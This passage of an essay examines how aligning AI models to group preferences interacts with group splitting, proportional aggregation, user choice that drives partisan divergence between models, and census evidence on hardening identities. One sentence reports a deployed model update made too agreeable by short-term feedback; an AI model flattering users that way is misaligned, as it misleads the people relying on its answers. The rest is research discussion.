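If A's 600 members rank the answers X, Y, Z and B's 400 rank them Y, Z, X, the limits for X, Y and Z are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The model gives X in 60 per cent of replies and Y in 40 per cent, which matches the share of members who rank each one first. A standard reward model would give Y the highest reward, as in the similar example near the beginning, and with enough training the model would give Y almost every time.

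In the tied example, all three limits are 0.5, so each answer appears in a third of replies. An answer that half the population likes best therefore gets only two thirds of its proper share. Kim and colleagues prove that, with three answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a higher fraction for every population.

A's split doesn't change any of the comparisons, so this method is split-invariant, but only if the developer keeps sampling people rather than societies. Recruiting 100 raters from each society would give A's people three quarters of the comparisons after the split, which would bring back equal weight per society without anyone having chosen it. The same condition applies to ordinary reward fitting.

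People might still lie about their preferences, perhaps by ranking a strong rival last. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share $w$ of the population can't push its favourite above $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)$ of replies by misreporting. This ceiling is 70 per cent for B and 51 per cent for a group with 2 per cent of the population, so it gives everyone else little protection. A sharper version of the bound is $u/(u + 1 - w)$, where $u$ is the upper limit for the group's favourite. If $u$ is 5 per cent for the small group, misreporting can't raise its favourite above about 5 per cent of replies.

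Choosing proportionally produces less popular results. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the films chosen by the proportional method to random ones 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for standard RLHF. But the worst-represented favourite received about half its proper share under the proportional method, and nothing under RLHF. The method also has a setting that gradually shifts it towards the majority's choice. At a moderate setting, the average gain from misreporting preferences was below 0.1 percentage points, compared with 6 points under RLHF.

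Tests on a language model gave less clear results. For preferences about style, the worst-served group went from 0.38 of its proper share under ordinary training to 0.50. For preferences about the level of expertise, it went only from 0.13 to 0.14. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

### Duplicate answers are a different problem

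*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) also deals with duplication, but its clones are nearly identical answers, such as two replies that differ by one synonym. A method is clone-robust if adding such an answer to the training data hardly changes the rewards.

Standard reward fitting fails this test because an answer's Borda score, its average win rate, depends on which other answers are in the data. With A's and B's rankings above, Y wins 70 per cent of the time on average and X wins 60 per cent. If the data also contain three rewordings of X, Y is compared four times instead of once with the answer it does worst against, and its average falls to 52 per cent. X's average falls only to 54 per cent, so X now scores higher than Y, although nobody's opinion has changed.

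Procaccia and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data, and they prove that the corrected method is clone-robust. In their test on answers to a single prompt, rated by language models, duplicates affected the corrected method much less than they affected the standard one.

This correction does not address A's split, which duplicates a group without changing the answers. Conversely, standard reward fitting with equal weight per member is split-invariant but not clone-robust, so a developer has to check for the two properties separately.

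The same correction might also apply to groups, giving a society less weight when others have nearly the same preferences. A's three successors would then count as roughly one society, and their share would return to about half. But two societies that had never been connected and happened to agree would also count as one, which their members could reasonably resent.

### Extra weight for small groups

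B has 40 per cent of the vegetarians, but when each member has equal weight, only 4 per cent of replies give B's preferred answer. This happens mostly because training amplifies the majority's preference, so the gap is a weaker argument for giving B extra weight than it appears. A proportional method would give B's answer in about 40 per cent of replies without counting any member more than once.

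Proportionality helps a very small group less. Suppose twenty of the 1,000 members have a severe nut allergy and want a warning on every recipe that contains nuts, while the other 980 slightly prefer shorter recipes. Proportionality would put the warning on 2 per cent of the recipes, which would be useless. Pairwise comparisons also give a danger to life the same weight as a mild dislike of clutter. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related general result, that the gap between a pooled reward and a group's own reward has a minimum size, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Giving the group extra weight is one way to close that gap.

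Any formula that gives small groups more weight per member also gives large groups a reason to divide. A formula that favours small groups less reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If each society's weight is the square root of its membership, A starts with 55 per cent of the total weight, and its three successors together have 68 per cent.

B could respond to A's split by dividing into three as well, which would return each side to half the total weight. If both sides kept dividing until every group had one member, A's people would again have 60 per cent, the same share as if weight were assigned per person. Evidence about actual institutions is needed to know whether people would form groups to gain weight.

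Groups that can't usefully divide would lose most from this race. If the twenty people with allergies leave to form a third society, and each society has equal weight, they have a third of the total. Once A and B have each divided into three, they have a seventh, and if everyone ends up in a society of one, the twenty together have 2 per cent. The extra weight intended for a small minority would have gone to large groups that registered more societies.

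A minimum size limits how far groups can split to gain weight, but it can exclude the people the rule was meant to protect. With a minimum of 150 members, A could form at most four societies and B two, giving A's people two thirds of the weight. The people with allergies would have no society. A worst-off-group rule would protect them without rewarding groups for splitting into exact copies, but it would also give power to a single member who holds an extreme opinion or pretends to.

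The developer could instead give extra weight only to a fixed list of groups. Nobody could gain by registering new groups, but the list would shut out genuine newcomers, such as the thirty relaxed vegetarians who founded their own society. To avoid this, the developer would also have to guarantee something to any sufficiently large coalition, whether or not it is on the list.

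## How users' choices and their feedback drive models apart

In the examples so far, vegetarians have split over eggs or a magazine, and developers have had to respond. Assistants can also contribute to these splits. People tend to use the model that suits them, their feedback trains it, and the training changes whom it suits next. If a provider retrains only on its own users' ratings, its model follows the preferences of whoever still uses it, so the market determines the unit of alignment.

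### When there is only one model

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how this can go wrong when unhappy users can only stay or leave. In each round, a service fits its model to the average user, and every group then loses members at a rate that depends on how badly the model serves it:

$$n_k^{t+1} = n_k^{t}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

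Here $n_k$ is the number of users from group $k$, and $R_k$ is their average loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from what they want. The function $\nu$ gives the fraction who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose half the users want an answer at −1 and half want one at +1. Each user's loss $R$ is the squared distance between the answer they want and the one they get. Each round, a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, and equal numbers of newcomers join the two groups. The service answers with the average of what its users want, which is 0 at first, so 37 per cent of each group stays. This balance is unstable. If the second group gets slightly larger, the average moves towards +1, so its members stay longer and the others leave sooner. While the lead is small it grows by about 10 per cent a round, and the service ends up answering close to +1. If only 27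 per cent of each group stayed at the balance point, the newcomers would be enough to hold the answer at 0.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two equal groups that a single rule could have served well. Because of chance differences, one group had almost vanished from the data after 500 rounds. Their remedy, a form of worst-case training, concentrates on the examples the model currently handles worst. It resembles the worst-off-group rule but needs no group labels, and in the simulation it kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80 per cent.

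They then tested the remedy, worst-case training, on autocomplete systems built from tweets in African-American and Standard American English. People retyped tweets from one dialect, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. Among those assigned African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the system from 70 to 85 per cent. The researchers only simulated the long-run effects, using these stated intentions. The method also can't distinguish a neglected minority from people who deliberately enter bad data.

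### When users can switch

With several services, people who leave one can go to another, which then learns from them. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, worked out where this leads. They divide the population into groups, which can be as large as a generation or as small as one person. Each group gradually moves its use towards the services that suit it better:

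$$\alpha_{ij}^{t+1} \propto \alpha_{ij}^{t}\, e^{-\gamma R_i(\theta_j)}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of group $i$'s use that goes to service $j$, $R_i(\theta_j)$ is the group's average loss with that service's model, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly people move. Each service then adjusts its model $\theta_j$ to reduce the average loss of the users it has now:

$$\theta_j^{t+1} = \theta_j^{t} - \gamma_t \nabla \bar R_j(\theta_j^{t}).$$

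Here $\bar R_j$ is that average, and the formula moves the model a small step of size $\gamma_t$ in the direction that lowers $\bar R_j$ fastest. The services don't know who belongs to which group, and neither the services nor the users plan ahead.

Dean and colleagues prove that any equilibrium the market returns to after a small disturbance is normally segmented, meaning that each group uses only one service. A group can be spread over several services only if they all serve it as well as any model could, and an arbitrarily small change in what people want can upset that arrangement. The proof assumes that a group's loss rises ever more steeply as a model moves away from the group's ideal.

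For example, on the same scale of egg policies from 0 (never) to 10 (always), 400 of the vegetarians from the previous section want 2, 200 want 5, 200 want 6 and 200 want 10. If loss is the squared distance between an assistant's policy and what a user wants, each assistant settles at the average of what its users want.

| Who uses each assistant | Where the assistants settle | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
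| Everyone shares one | 5 | 8.8 |
| Those who want 2; those who want 5, 6 or 10 | 2 and 7 | 2.8 |
| Those who want 2 or 5; those who want 6 or 10 | 3 and 8 | 2.8 |
| Those who want 2, 5 or 6; those who want 10 | 3.75 and 10 | 2.55 |

All three divisions are stable because every group is closer to its own assistant than to the other one. Two assistants that both started at 5, each with half of every group, would not stay there. If a few more of the people who want 2 happened to use the first assistant, retraining would move it below 5 and the second above 5, which would attract more of them to the first. The split between assistants can also differ from the split between societies. In the second division, the members of society A who want 5 share an assistant with society B.

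The proof adds up everyone's loss across all the services. This total falls when users move to a service that suits them better or when a service retrains for the users it has, so the market can be stable only at a low point of the total. For any fixed set of models, the total is a straight-line function of how the groups divide their use. If every service retrains perfectly for each possible division, the total follows the lowest of these lines, which makes a curve that bulges upwards. The low points of such a curve are at its ends, where each group uses only one service. A group can be divided between services at a low point only in the fragile case where the curve is flat there.

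Since the total never rises, sorting improves the average fit. Adding services can improve it further. If one service splits into two identical copies that share its users, and at least one group was imperfectly served, a small disturbance moves the market towards a lower total. But some groups can end up worse off. The 200 people who want 5 were perfectly served when everyone shared one assistant, and all three divisions serve them less well. In a simulation of 50 groups by Dean and colleagues, the average fit also improved as the number of services grew, but some groups were served less well.

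The market can also get stuck at a poor division, such as one with an average loss of 2.8 when 2.55 was possible. Dean and colleagues show that this gap can be arbitrarily large and that even the best division can serve a small group very badly.

The market may not settle if users want something other than a model that fits them well. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) models loan applicants who go to whichever lender will approve them. If a lender retrains only on its current customers, its data no longer includes the risky applicants who have gone elsewhere, and it can start approving them again. The lenders' rules may therefore keep changing indefinitely. Retraining on past data as well can make the rules settle.

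User loyalty can also keep a service from learning to serve the whole population. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) assume that each user chooses a fixed preferred service with probability $\tau$ and otherwise chooses the one that performs best. They prove that when $\tau$ is at least one half, a service can end up serving its own users perfectly and the population as a whole arbitrarily badly, because it never sees the users it would need to learn from. This can happen even when a single model could have served everyone well. Narang and colleagues propose that services query their rivals' models and learn from the answers, which works if they query a known market leader or if most rivals are good.

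That remedy suits questions on which one model could serve everyone. No single model could serve both strict and relaxed vegetarians, so an assistant for one group that learned from its rival would partly adopt the other group's preferences.

### Sorted and pooled feedback

These results describe fairly simple prediction models. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested whether different audiences can also make language models diverge. They trained pairs of identical models on sorted feedback, in which each model learns only from its own politically distinct audience. One model's audience was 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other's was the reverse.

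Törnberg and colleagues simulated the audiences. They took the 500 training questions from American opinion surveys on which the parties differed most, and the starting model wrote eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users marked the answer their party supported most as better and the one it supported least as worse. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train each copy on its audience's choices. They then tested the copies on 160 other questions with large partisan gaps, without including any information about who was asking.

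The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41 per cent of the test questions, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 per cent for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats relative to Republicans than the other copy's. If the direction were random, all five runs with a given model would go in the predicted direction about 3 per cent of the time.

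This is good evidence that the audience's politics affected the models, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Training involves some randomness, so two copies might have disagreed on some questions even if they had been trained on the same audience, and the experiment included no such pairs for comparison. The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones, since every simulated Democrat preferred the party's most popular answer to a given question, which many actual Democrats reject. Gentler training produced differences on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions in the two models tested.

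The effect sometimes extended to subjects on which the models had received no feedback. Törnberg and colleagues removed one broad area at a time from training, such as economic or foreign policy, and then tested the models on it. The Qwen copies still differed on 34 to 40 per cent of questions, depending on the prompt's wording, and in the expected political direction. With Mistral, a stable political difference carried over mainly to economics and welfare. GPT-OSS also diverged, but the direction varied. Some of these tests were very small; the one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

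The researchers then replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback drawn from the general population. Replacing all of it pools the feedback, so every model learns from all audiences together.

| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from one run of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Repeating the first row's run with a different random seed gave 26.9 per cent, so a difference of 5 points may be chance, but the overall fall of 28 points is much too large to be. The evidence that differences build up as more people give feedback is weaker. Divergence rose from 20.6 to 26.9 to 32.9 per cent as the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50, but these steps are only slightly larger than the gap between the two runs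 that differed only in their seed.

Pooling feedback keeps models alike, but it doesn't settle whose preferences they should share. Suppose the original vegetarian society's sixty relaxed and forty strict members used separate assistants. Training each assistant only on its own users' feedback would give each side an assistant that agreed with it. Pooled feedback, with the same training as before, would make both assistants permit eggs in 96 per cent of replies, and the strict members would have no better assistant to switch to. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which groups a shared target represents and when to protect a minority from the majority.

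A single model might avoid this choice by giving each side different answers. To test this, the researchers trained one copy of each model on a balanced mixture of feedback that stated each user's party. They then asked each copy the same questions, identifying the user as a Democrat or as a Republican.

| Model | Two copies with sorted feedback | One copy told the user's party |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% answered differently | 3–4% answered differently |
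| Mistral-7B | 12% | 19–24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% | Effects varied with the prompt |

The model whose copies diverged least from each other adapted most to the individual user, and Qwen showed the opposite pattern. The last column has only one run per model, so this is only weak evidence that one kind of adaptation can replace the other.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models already adapt to the politics a user states. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ideology influenced the answers of every model it tested more than any other biographical detail. But the adaptation may favour one side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Elon Musk's Grok accommodated conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers. A model like that would do little to stop liberals from switching to another model.

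### A simulated market of four models

To see what repeated choice and retraining might do, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The users belong to two camps centred on −0.4 and +0.4, and their own views never change. The models start close to 0. In each round, users choose a model, with a higher chance of picking one near their own position, and each model then moves:

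$$z' = z + \eta(f - z) - \lambda z.$$

Here $z$ is the model's position and $f$ is the average feedback from its current users. The parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly the model responds to feedback, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly its developer pulls it back towards a neutral baseline at 0. The model stops moving when the two pulls cancel, at

$$z^{*} = \frac{\eta f}{\eta + \lambda}.$$

Suppose a model has only right-leaning users, whose feedback averages 0.4. With $\eta$ at 0.05 and $\lambda$ at 0.01, the model settles at 0.33, covering half the distance in about 11 rounds. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.05 lowers the final value to 0.20.

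These figures assume that the audience is already fully sorted. In the simulation, the audience depends on where the models stand, and small differences grow only if users care enough about political fit. Write $\alpha$ for how much they care. In a simplified market with two models at equal distances from 0 and every user at −0.4 or +0.4, the right-hand model's feedback averages $0.4\tanh(\alpha z)$, which is about $0.4\alpha z$ while $z$ is small. The models then move apart if

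$$\eta(0.4\alpha - 1) > \lambda.$$

In this simplified version, the models separate only if $\alpha$ is above 3 with the weaker pull or above 5 with the stronger one. At the main simulation's value of 4, they separate under the weaker pull and drift back together under the stronger one. When they separate, they settle about 0.26 from the centre, and 89 per cent of each audience comes from the camp on its model's side. For the models to settle at 0.20 under the stronger pull, something else, such as brand loyalty, would have to keep the audience sorted by camp.

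The full simulation behaved much the same way. Models that started slightly to one side generally stayed there, and their starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.97. Shuffling the feedback among models largely removed the separation, even though users still chose as before. Giving every model the same pooled target had a similar effect. The separation was stronger when users tended to return to the same model.

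### Do people choose a model by party?

The estimates of $\alpha$ come from a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, which Törnberg and colleagues summarise. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one.

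A gap of this kind could mean that people react strongly to small political differences between models or weakly to large ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore calculated $\alpha$ under two assumptions about the distance users perceive between models. In the table, this distance is half the gap between the more and less congenial models.

| Gap between the parties' choices | Perceived distance of 0.05 | Perceived distance of 0.10 |
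|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| 19.9 points | 4.03 | 2.02 |

Only one of the four values is above the threshold of 3, and it is nearly equal to the value in the main simulation. Habit could push a borderline case over the threshold, since 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred. The study's persistence estimates imply a return rate of about 65 per cent when the models had neutral labels and 77 per cent when participants saw the models' names, compared with 25 per cent for random choice among four. Seeing the names seems to strengthen the habit, but most of the effect remains without them.

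Users divide more visibly along political lines when they can see a model's political leaning. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 293 Americans chose between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one used left-leaning news outlets and the other used right-leaning ones. Participants saw examples of these outlets before choosing. Eighty-nine per cent of liberals and 75 per cent of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, while 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

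Even this choice produced less lopsided audiences than the training experiment assumed. Conservatives made up 36 per cent of participants, so they were about a fifth of the left-leaning bot's users and between 60 and 76 per cent of the right-leaning bot's. The closest match in the pooling experiment is probably the row with half the feedback pooled. That row corresponds to audiences split 70 to 30 if the general population divides evenly between the parties, and its models still differed on 17 per cent of questions. Participants in the fact-checking study also had no neutral bot to choose.

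He and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok for fact-checks rather than Perplexity, a more neutral service. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, the two services strongly disagreed on 13.6 per cent of the posts that both had checked, with one calling a claim true and the other false. Much of that disagreement may be ordinary error, since each agreed with human fact-checkers only a little over half the time.

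The wider market looks much less divided. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 per cent of American adults said they had used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Copilot and 14 per cent Meta AI. Only 8 per cent had used Grok and 6 per cent Claude, the two systems over which the parties divided in the companion experiment. Pew counted anyone who had ever used each chatbot and broke the results down by age but not by party, so its figures cannot show that ChatGPT's audience is politically balanced.

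Other figures make a large imbalance seem unlikely for now. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. If the parties were the same size, Democrats would make up about 55 per cent of the two parties' frequent users. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the study accounted for education. A few general-purpose chatbots also dominate the market, and they already mix much of the feedback that separate partisan models would keep apart, although a provider could still split its own users into groups and keep each group's feedback separate.

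### The link nobody has tested

No study has shown that users choose between models because of the differences that their own feedback creates. The companion experiment used existing systems, which differ in quality, style and reputation as well as politics. Reputation can also mislead users about a model's politics. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who compared the major models of mid-2025 judged Grok's answers to contentious questions the most left-wing, so a conservative who picked Grok for its owner's politics would not have been choosing the most conservative answers.

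Törnberg and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which. The result is hard to predict. The copies differed on 12 to 41 per cent of questions selected for their large partisan gaps, but someone who mostly wants help with recipes and spreadsheets might use either for months without noticing. If users can't tell the models apart, the models could still drift apart if brands kept their audiences sorted, but the drift would not affect which model users choose.

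Companies can also create political differences between models without any input from users. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots' test results with earlier ones and found a clear move to the right only in Grok, which it attributes to fine-tuning by Grok's developer. In July 2025, Musk publicly apologised for one of Grok's answers that he disliked, and a new version gave a different answer the next day. The social media company Gab deliberately built a conservative chatbot, Arya. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found a further shift to the right between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but comparing versions cannot separate the effect of the owner's decisions from that of users.

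User feedback has changed a deployed model at least once. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports that OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model too agreeable and promised to rely less on short-term feedback. This episode resembles the identity-cue experiment more than a partisan split, because the model became more likely to agree with whoever was using it.

Providers disclose little about how they use ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this feedback is sorted. Before each release, a provider could test how much the mix of users affects its model by retraining copies on feedback from different mixes and comparing the copies' answers. Small differences would suggest that the mix matters little, at least for the questions tested.

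## Whether counting people by group hardens the groups

To test how the mix of its users affects a model, or to give one group extra weight, a provider has to record who belongs to which group. Governments have done this for more than two centuries, through censuses, identity cards and laws that reserve jobs or seats. Their experience is the closest long-run evidence on whether such records harden groups, by making it harder to move between them or by moving their views or feelings further apart.

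In many places, the boundaries between groups used to be vaguer. According to *Census and Identity*, a volume edited by Kertzer and Arel, people often thought of themselves simply as "from here" until modern states sorted them into categories that officials could work with. A form with one box for religion forces someone who prays at both a temple and a shrine to choose between them. But ticking a box once a decade doesn't obviously change anyone's loyalties, so anyone who claims that counting hardens groups needs to explain how.

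### Growing into a category

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" in which experts classify people, those people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) gives multiple personality as an easy example. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it after some sensational cases. Patients at first had two or three personalities, as their doctors expected. Within a decade the average was seventeen, and doctors had added the new symptoms to the diagnosis. In 1983 Hacking confidently said there would never be bars for people with multiple personalities, as there were gay bars, but he went to one in 1991.

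A name could not have done this by itself. Hacking lists five things that act on one another: the classification, the people, institutions such as clinics and talk shows, experts, and what people think they know about the condition, whether or not it is true. He argues from the narrower claim that by 1985 multiple personality had become a way to live and to understand oneself, which it had not been in 1955. He also thinks it true that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, but finds that statement too brief and contentious to rely on.

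The vegetarian society could start such a loop by recording each member as "strict" or "relaxed" and holding separate dinners. A member who eats eggs twice a year might tick "relaxed" without much thought, make friends at the relaxed dinners and start eating eggs every week. The society could then reasonably describe relaxed members as people who eat eggs every week.

Hacking's examples come mainly from medicine and social science. He also imagines Persian officials sorting conquered subjects for tax purposes, and suggests that some peoples would not have existed as peoples until an empire classified and taxed them. But he then sets ethnicity aside as a matter of brute power. His work explains how a census could change people but offers no evidence that censuses generally do.

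People can also use a category for purposes its makers never intended. Since an influential essay by Bernard Cohn in 1987, many scholars have argued that the British colonial census helped produce India's modern caste system. *Politics of Representation* (2021) objects that this work leaves out the Dalits, the people higher castes treated as untouchable, who used the counts to organise for their emancipation. Their campaign may have made the category more important, but it also let them challenge what the category had meant.

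### A group worth leading

A count can also harden groups by showing politicians how many supporters each group might supply. Chewas and Tumbukas live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi, which was drawn under colonial rule. Posner's (2004) *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* treats the border as a natural experiment, because the cultural differences between them are the same on both sides. Posner compared villages close to the border and found that the two peoples were political adversaries in Malawi and allies in Zambia. Villagers in Malawi were also much less willing than those in Zambia to marry or vote for someone from the other group.

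Posner attributes the difference to the groups' size. In Malawi, each group is a large enough share of the population for a politician to build a national following on it. In Zambia both are small, so politicians from the region gain more by appealing to them together as easterners. Other differences could also have contributed. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, promoted the Chewa language and removed Tumbuka from schools and radio. This is consistent with Posner's account, since favouring Chewas was politically useful only because there were so many of them, but a comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of one ruler.

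The comparison does show that a shared label and a distinct culture are not enough to make two groups hostile. It also suggests that the choice of whose preferences an assistant follows, a small community's or a whole country's, affects which divisions become important. Strict and relaxed vegetarians are rivals when they share their society's assistant, but they would probably campaign together if they had to compete for influence over a national assistant that kept suggesting beef.

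Redrawing boundaries can have a similar effect. *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions* (2017) reports that in newly created Indonesian districts, greater diversity was associated with closer elections and stronger preferences about politicians' ethnicity. Group sizes can also change. According to Posner, before colonial rule Bemba speakers were less than a tenth of the population of what is now Zambia and lived over a hundred miles from where the railway was later built. The policies of the colonial state, missionaries and mining companies helped make them the dominant group in the country's politics.

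### Fixed by recognition

The third mechanism doesn't require anyone to seek power. Appiah (2001), in *The State and the Shaping of Identity*, says that a social identity needs a widely known label, people who apply it to themselves, and others who treat them accordingly. Governments can strengthen all three. In the United States, "Hispanic" exists as an identity partly because the government recognised Mexican-Americans, Puerto Ricans and immigrants from dozens of countries as one group. Appiah later called this effect the Medusa syndrome, after the figure in Greek myth whose gaze turned people to stone.

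In Hacking's loop the category keeps changing along with the people. Official recognition can stop it from changing, because a law or a grant programme needs a definition that stays the same from year to year, and people who benefit from that definition have a reason to defend it. Appiah regards identities as materials people use to make their lives, and he does not conclude that governments should ignore them. He was at first inclined to treat them as the American constitution treats religions, allowing free exercise of them all without giving any official status, but he came to accept that a state may sometimes help to sustain them.

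Nancy Fraser's essay *Rethinking Recognition* (2000) is more concerned with what happens inside a group. She calls the problem reification, which means treating something that people made and could change as if it were fixed. When an institution recognises "the" identity of a group, members come under pressure to conform to it, and whoever speaks for the group gains power over those who disagree. Fraser would instead have institutions remove whatever prevents people from taking part as equals. For the vegetarians, this would mean making sure a relaxed member can get a useful answer about eggs without anyone first having to establish what vegetarians as such believe.

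Researchers can mistakenly treat separate, bounded groups as the basic parts of society and the main actors in its conflicts, a tendency Brubaker (2004) calls "groupism" in *Ethnicity without Groups*. A study that starts from a list of ethnic groups may find conflict between groups partly because its categories allow no other description of what happened.

### A thousand census forms

Lieberman and Singh (2012) predicted that official categories would make identities more important to people even when a government adopted them to accommodate a minority. In *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, Lieberman and Singh (2017) tested whether such categories were linked to conflict. They collected more than a thousand census questionnaires from over 150 countries, recorded whether each included questions about race, ethnicity, religion, language or caste, and compared the results with several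 records of later conflict.

The table gives the odds of conflict in countries that counted ethnic groups, as a multiple of the odds in countries that did not. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The figures are calculated from the coefficients in the paper's supplement. Each range covers seven versions of the analysis, which used different measures of ethnic diversity or of the groups' access to power.

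| Outcome | Period | Odds, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Violent ethnic conflict | 1990–96 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| Ethnic violence, by decade | 1950–2000 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Start of an ethnic armed conflict, by year | 1946–2005 | 2.1 to 2.9 |

The estimates in the first row are large but very imprecise. One of the seven is 8.2, and the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 36. The last row draws on far more observations. New ethnic wars began in 1.6 per cent of country-years, and about three quarters of country-years had ethnic counting, so the estimates imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.8 per cent without counting and 1.9 per cent with it. That is a serious difference for a country, though the risk in any one year is low even with counting.

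It is harder to tell whether the counting came first. Governments may count groups because those groups are already at odds. Lieberman and Singh call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and point to Africa, where anthropologists' records describe more than a thousand ethnic groups in the late nineteenth century. The territory of nearly every present-day African country contained several of them, yet in some of these countries no ethnic group matters in national politics. So diversity alone doesn't create political divisions. But measures of diversity don't capture tension between groups, and a government that expects trouble between two groups has good reason to count them.

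A stronger test compares each country with itself before and after a change in its census, which controls for permanent features such as terrain or colonial past. Lieberman and Singh ran such a test on the number of politically important ethnic groups, and the effect disappeared when they included Russia, the Soviet Union and China. They regard this as a distortion, because only those countries had more than twenty such groups. That is a fair statistical reason for leaving them out, but the exclusion is awkward. A theory about official categories ought to apply to the Soviet Union, which put each citizen's nationality in an internal passport, and to China, which keeps an official list of 56 peoples.

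The association between counting people by group and conflict held when Lieberman and Singh removed any single country or region. But the effect of a count may depend on political institutions. Where they are stable, publishing group sizes has been associated with a lower risk of conflict. Counting probably worsens divisions in some cases, but the evidence doesn't support a general estimate of how often.

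### Neither Bosniak, Croat nor Serb

In Bosnia, ethnic group membership decides who may hold some national offices. The constitution, part of the 1995 agreement that ended the war, gives the presidency to one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, and divides the fifteen seats of the upper house equally among the three peoples. It classes everyone else as "Others". Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could therefore vote but not stand for either body. In December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that excluding them was discrimination. It accepted that the rules had been meant to restore peace, but found that Bosnia could share power without shutting other communities out. Fifteen years later Bosnia had still not changed the rules.

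Bosnian law relies on what people declare, with no test of ancestry or language, so either man could have stood for election by calling himself a Croat, but he would have had to misdescribe himself. Belonging to an eligible group was not always enough either. Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak, could not stand for the presidency from the Serb part of the country, which elects only the Serb member. He won his own case in 2016.

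Fixed shares also give leaders a reason to care about the count. Before Bosnia's 2013 census, campaigners urged people to declare themselves "Bosniak" and not "Bosnian" or "Muslim", and Bosniaks made up 50.1 per cent of the recorded population. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census* compares Bosnia with Northern Ireland to see whether consociationalism, or sharing power among groups, always leads to such campaigns. The study distinguishes corporate designs, which name the groups in advance, from liberal ones, which share power among whichever groups win support. It finds some evidence that corporate designs encourage fights over the census and liberal ones don't, but other features of the two systems also mattered.

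Northern Ireland only partly fits the liberal kind. It allots most ministries to parties by the D'Hondt method, whatever community they come from. But members of its assembly must register as "unionist", "nationalist" or "other", and some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. In 2001 several members of the Alliance Party, which normally sits as "other", registered as unionists so that their votes would count as unionist votes in electing a First Minister.

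### Why some groups want to be counted

The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the theory of consociationalism for societies that were already divided. Under simple majority rule, a minority that always votes together may always lose. Lijphart proposed a coalition of all the main groups, proportional shares of public posts, a veto on vital matters, and control by each group over affairs such as its own schools. On this view, the division exists before the groups are recognized, and recognition gives people on the losing side a reason to stay in the system. Lijphart also preferred, where possible, to let groups define themselves through elections instead of listing them in a constitution, so the Bosnian case counts against one version of power-sharing more than against his general argument.

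The Netherlands, his original example, also counts against the claim that recognition makes groups permanent. For about half a century after 1917, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists had their own schools, newspapers, broadcasters and unions, while their leaders governed together. Despite decades of official support, these blocs began to break up from the 1960s as people left the churches and chose their own newspapers and parties.

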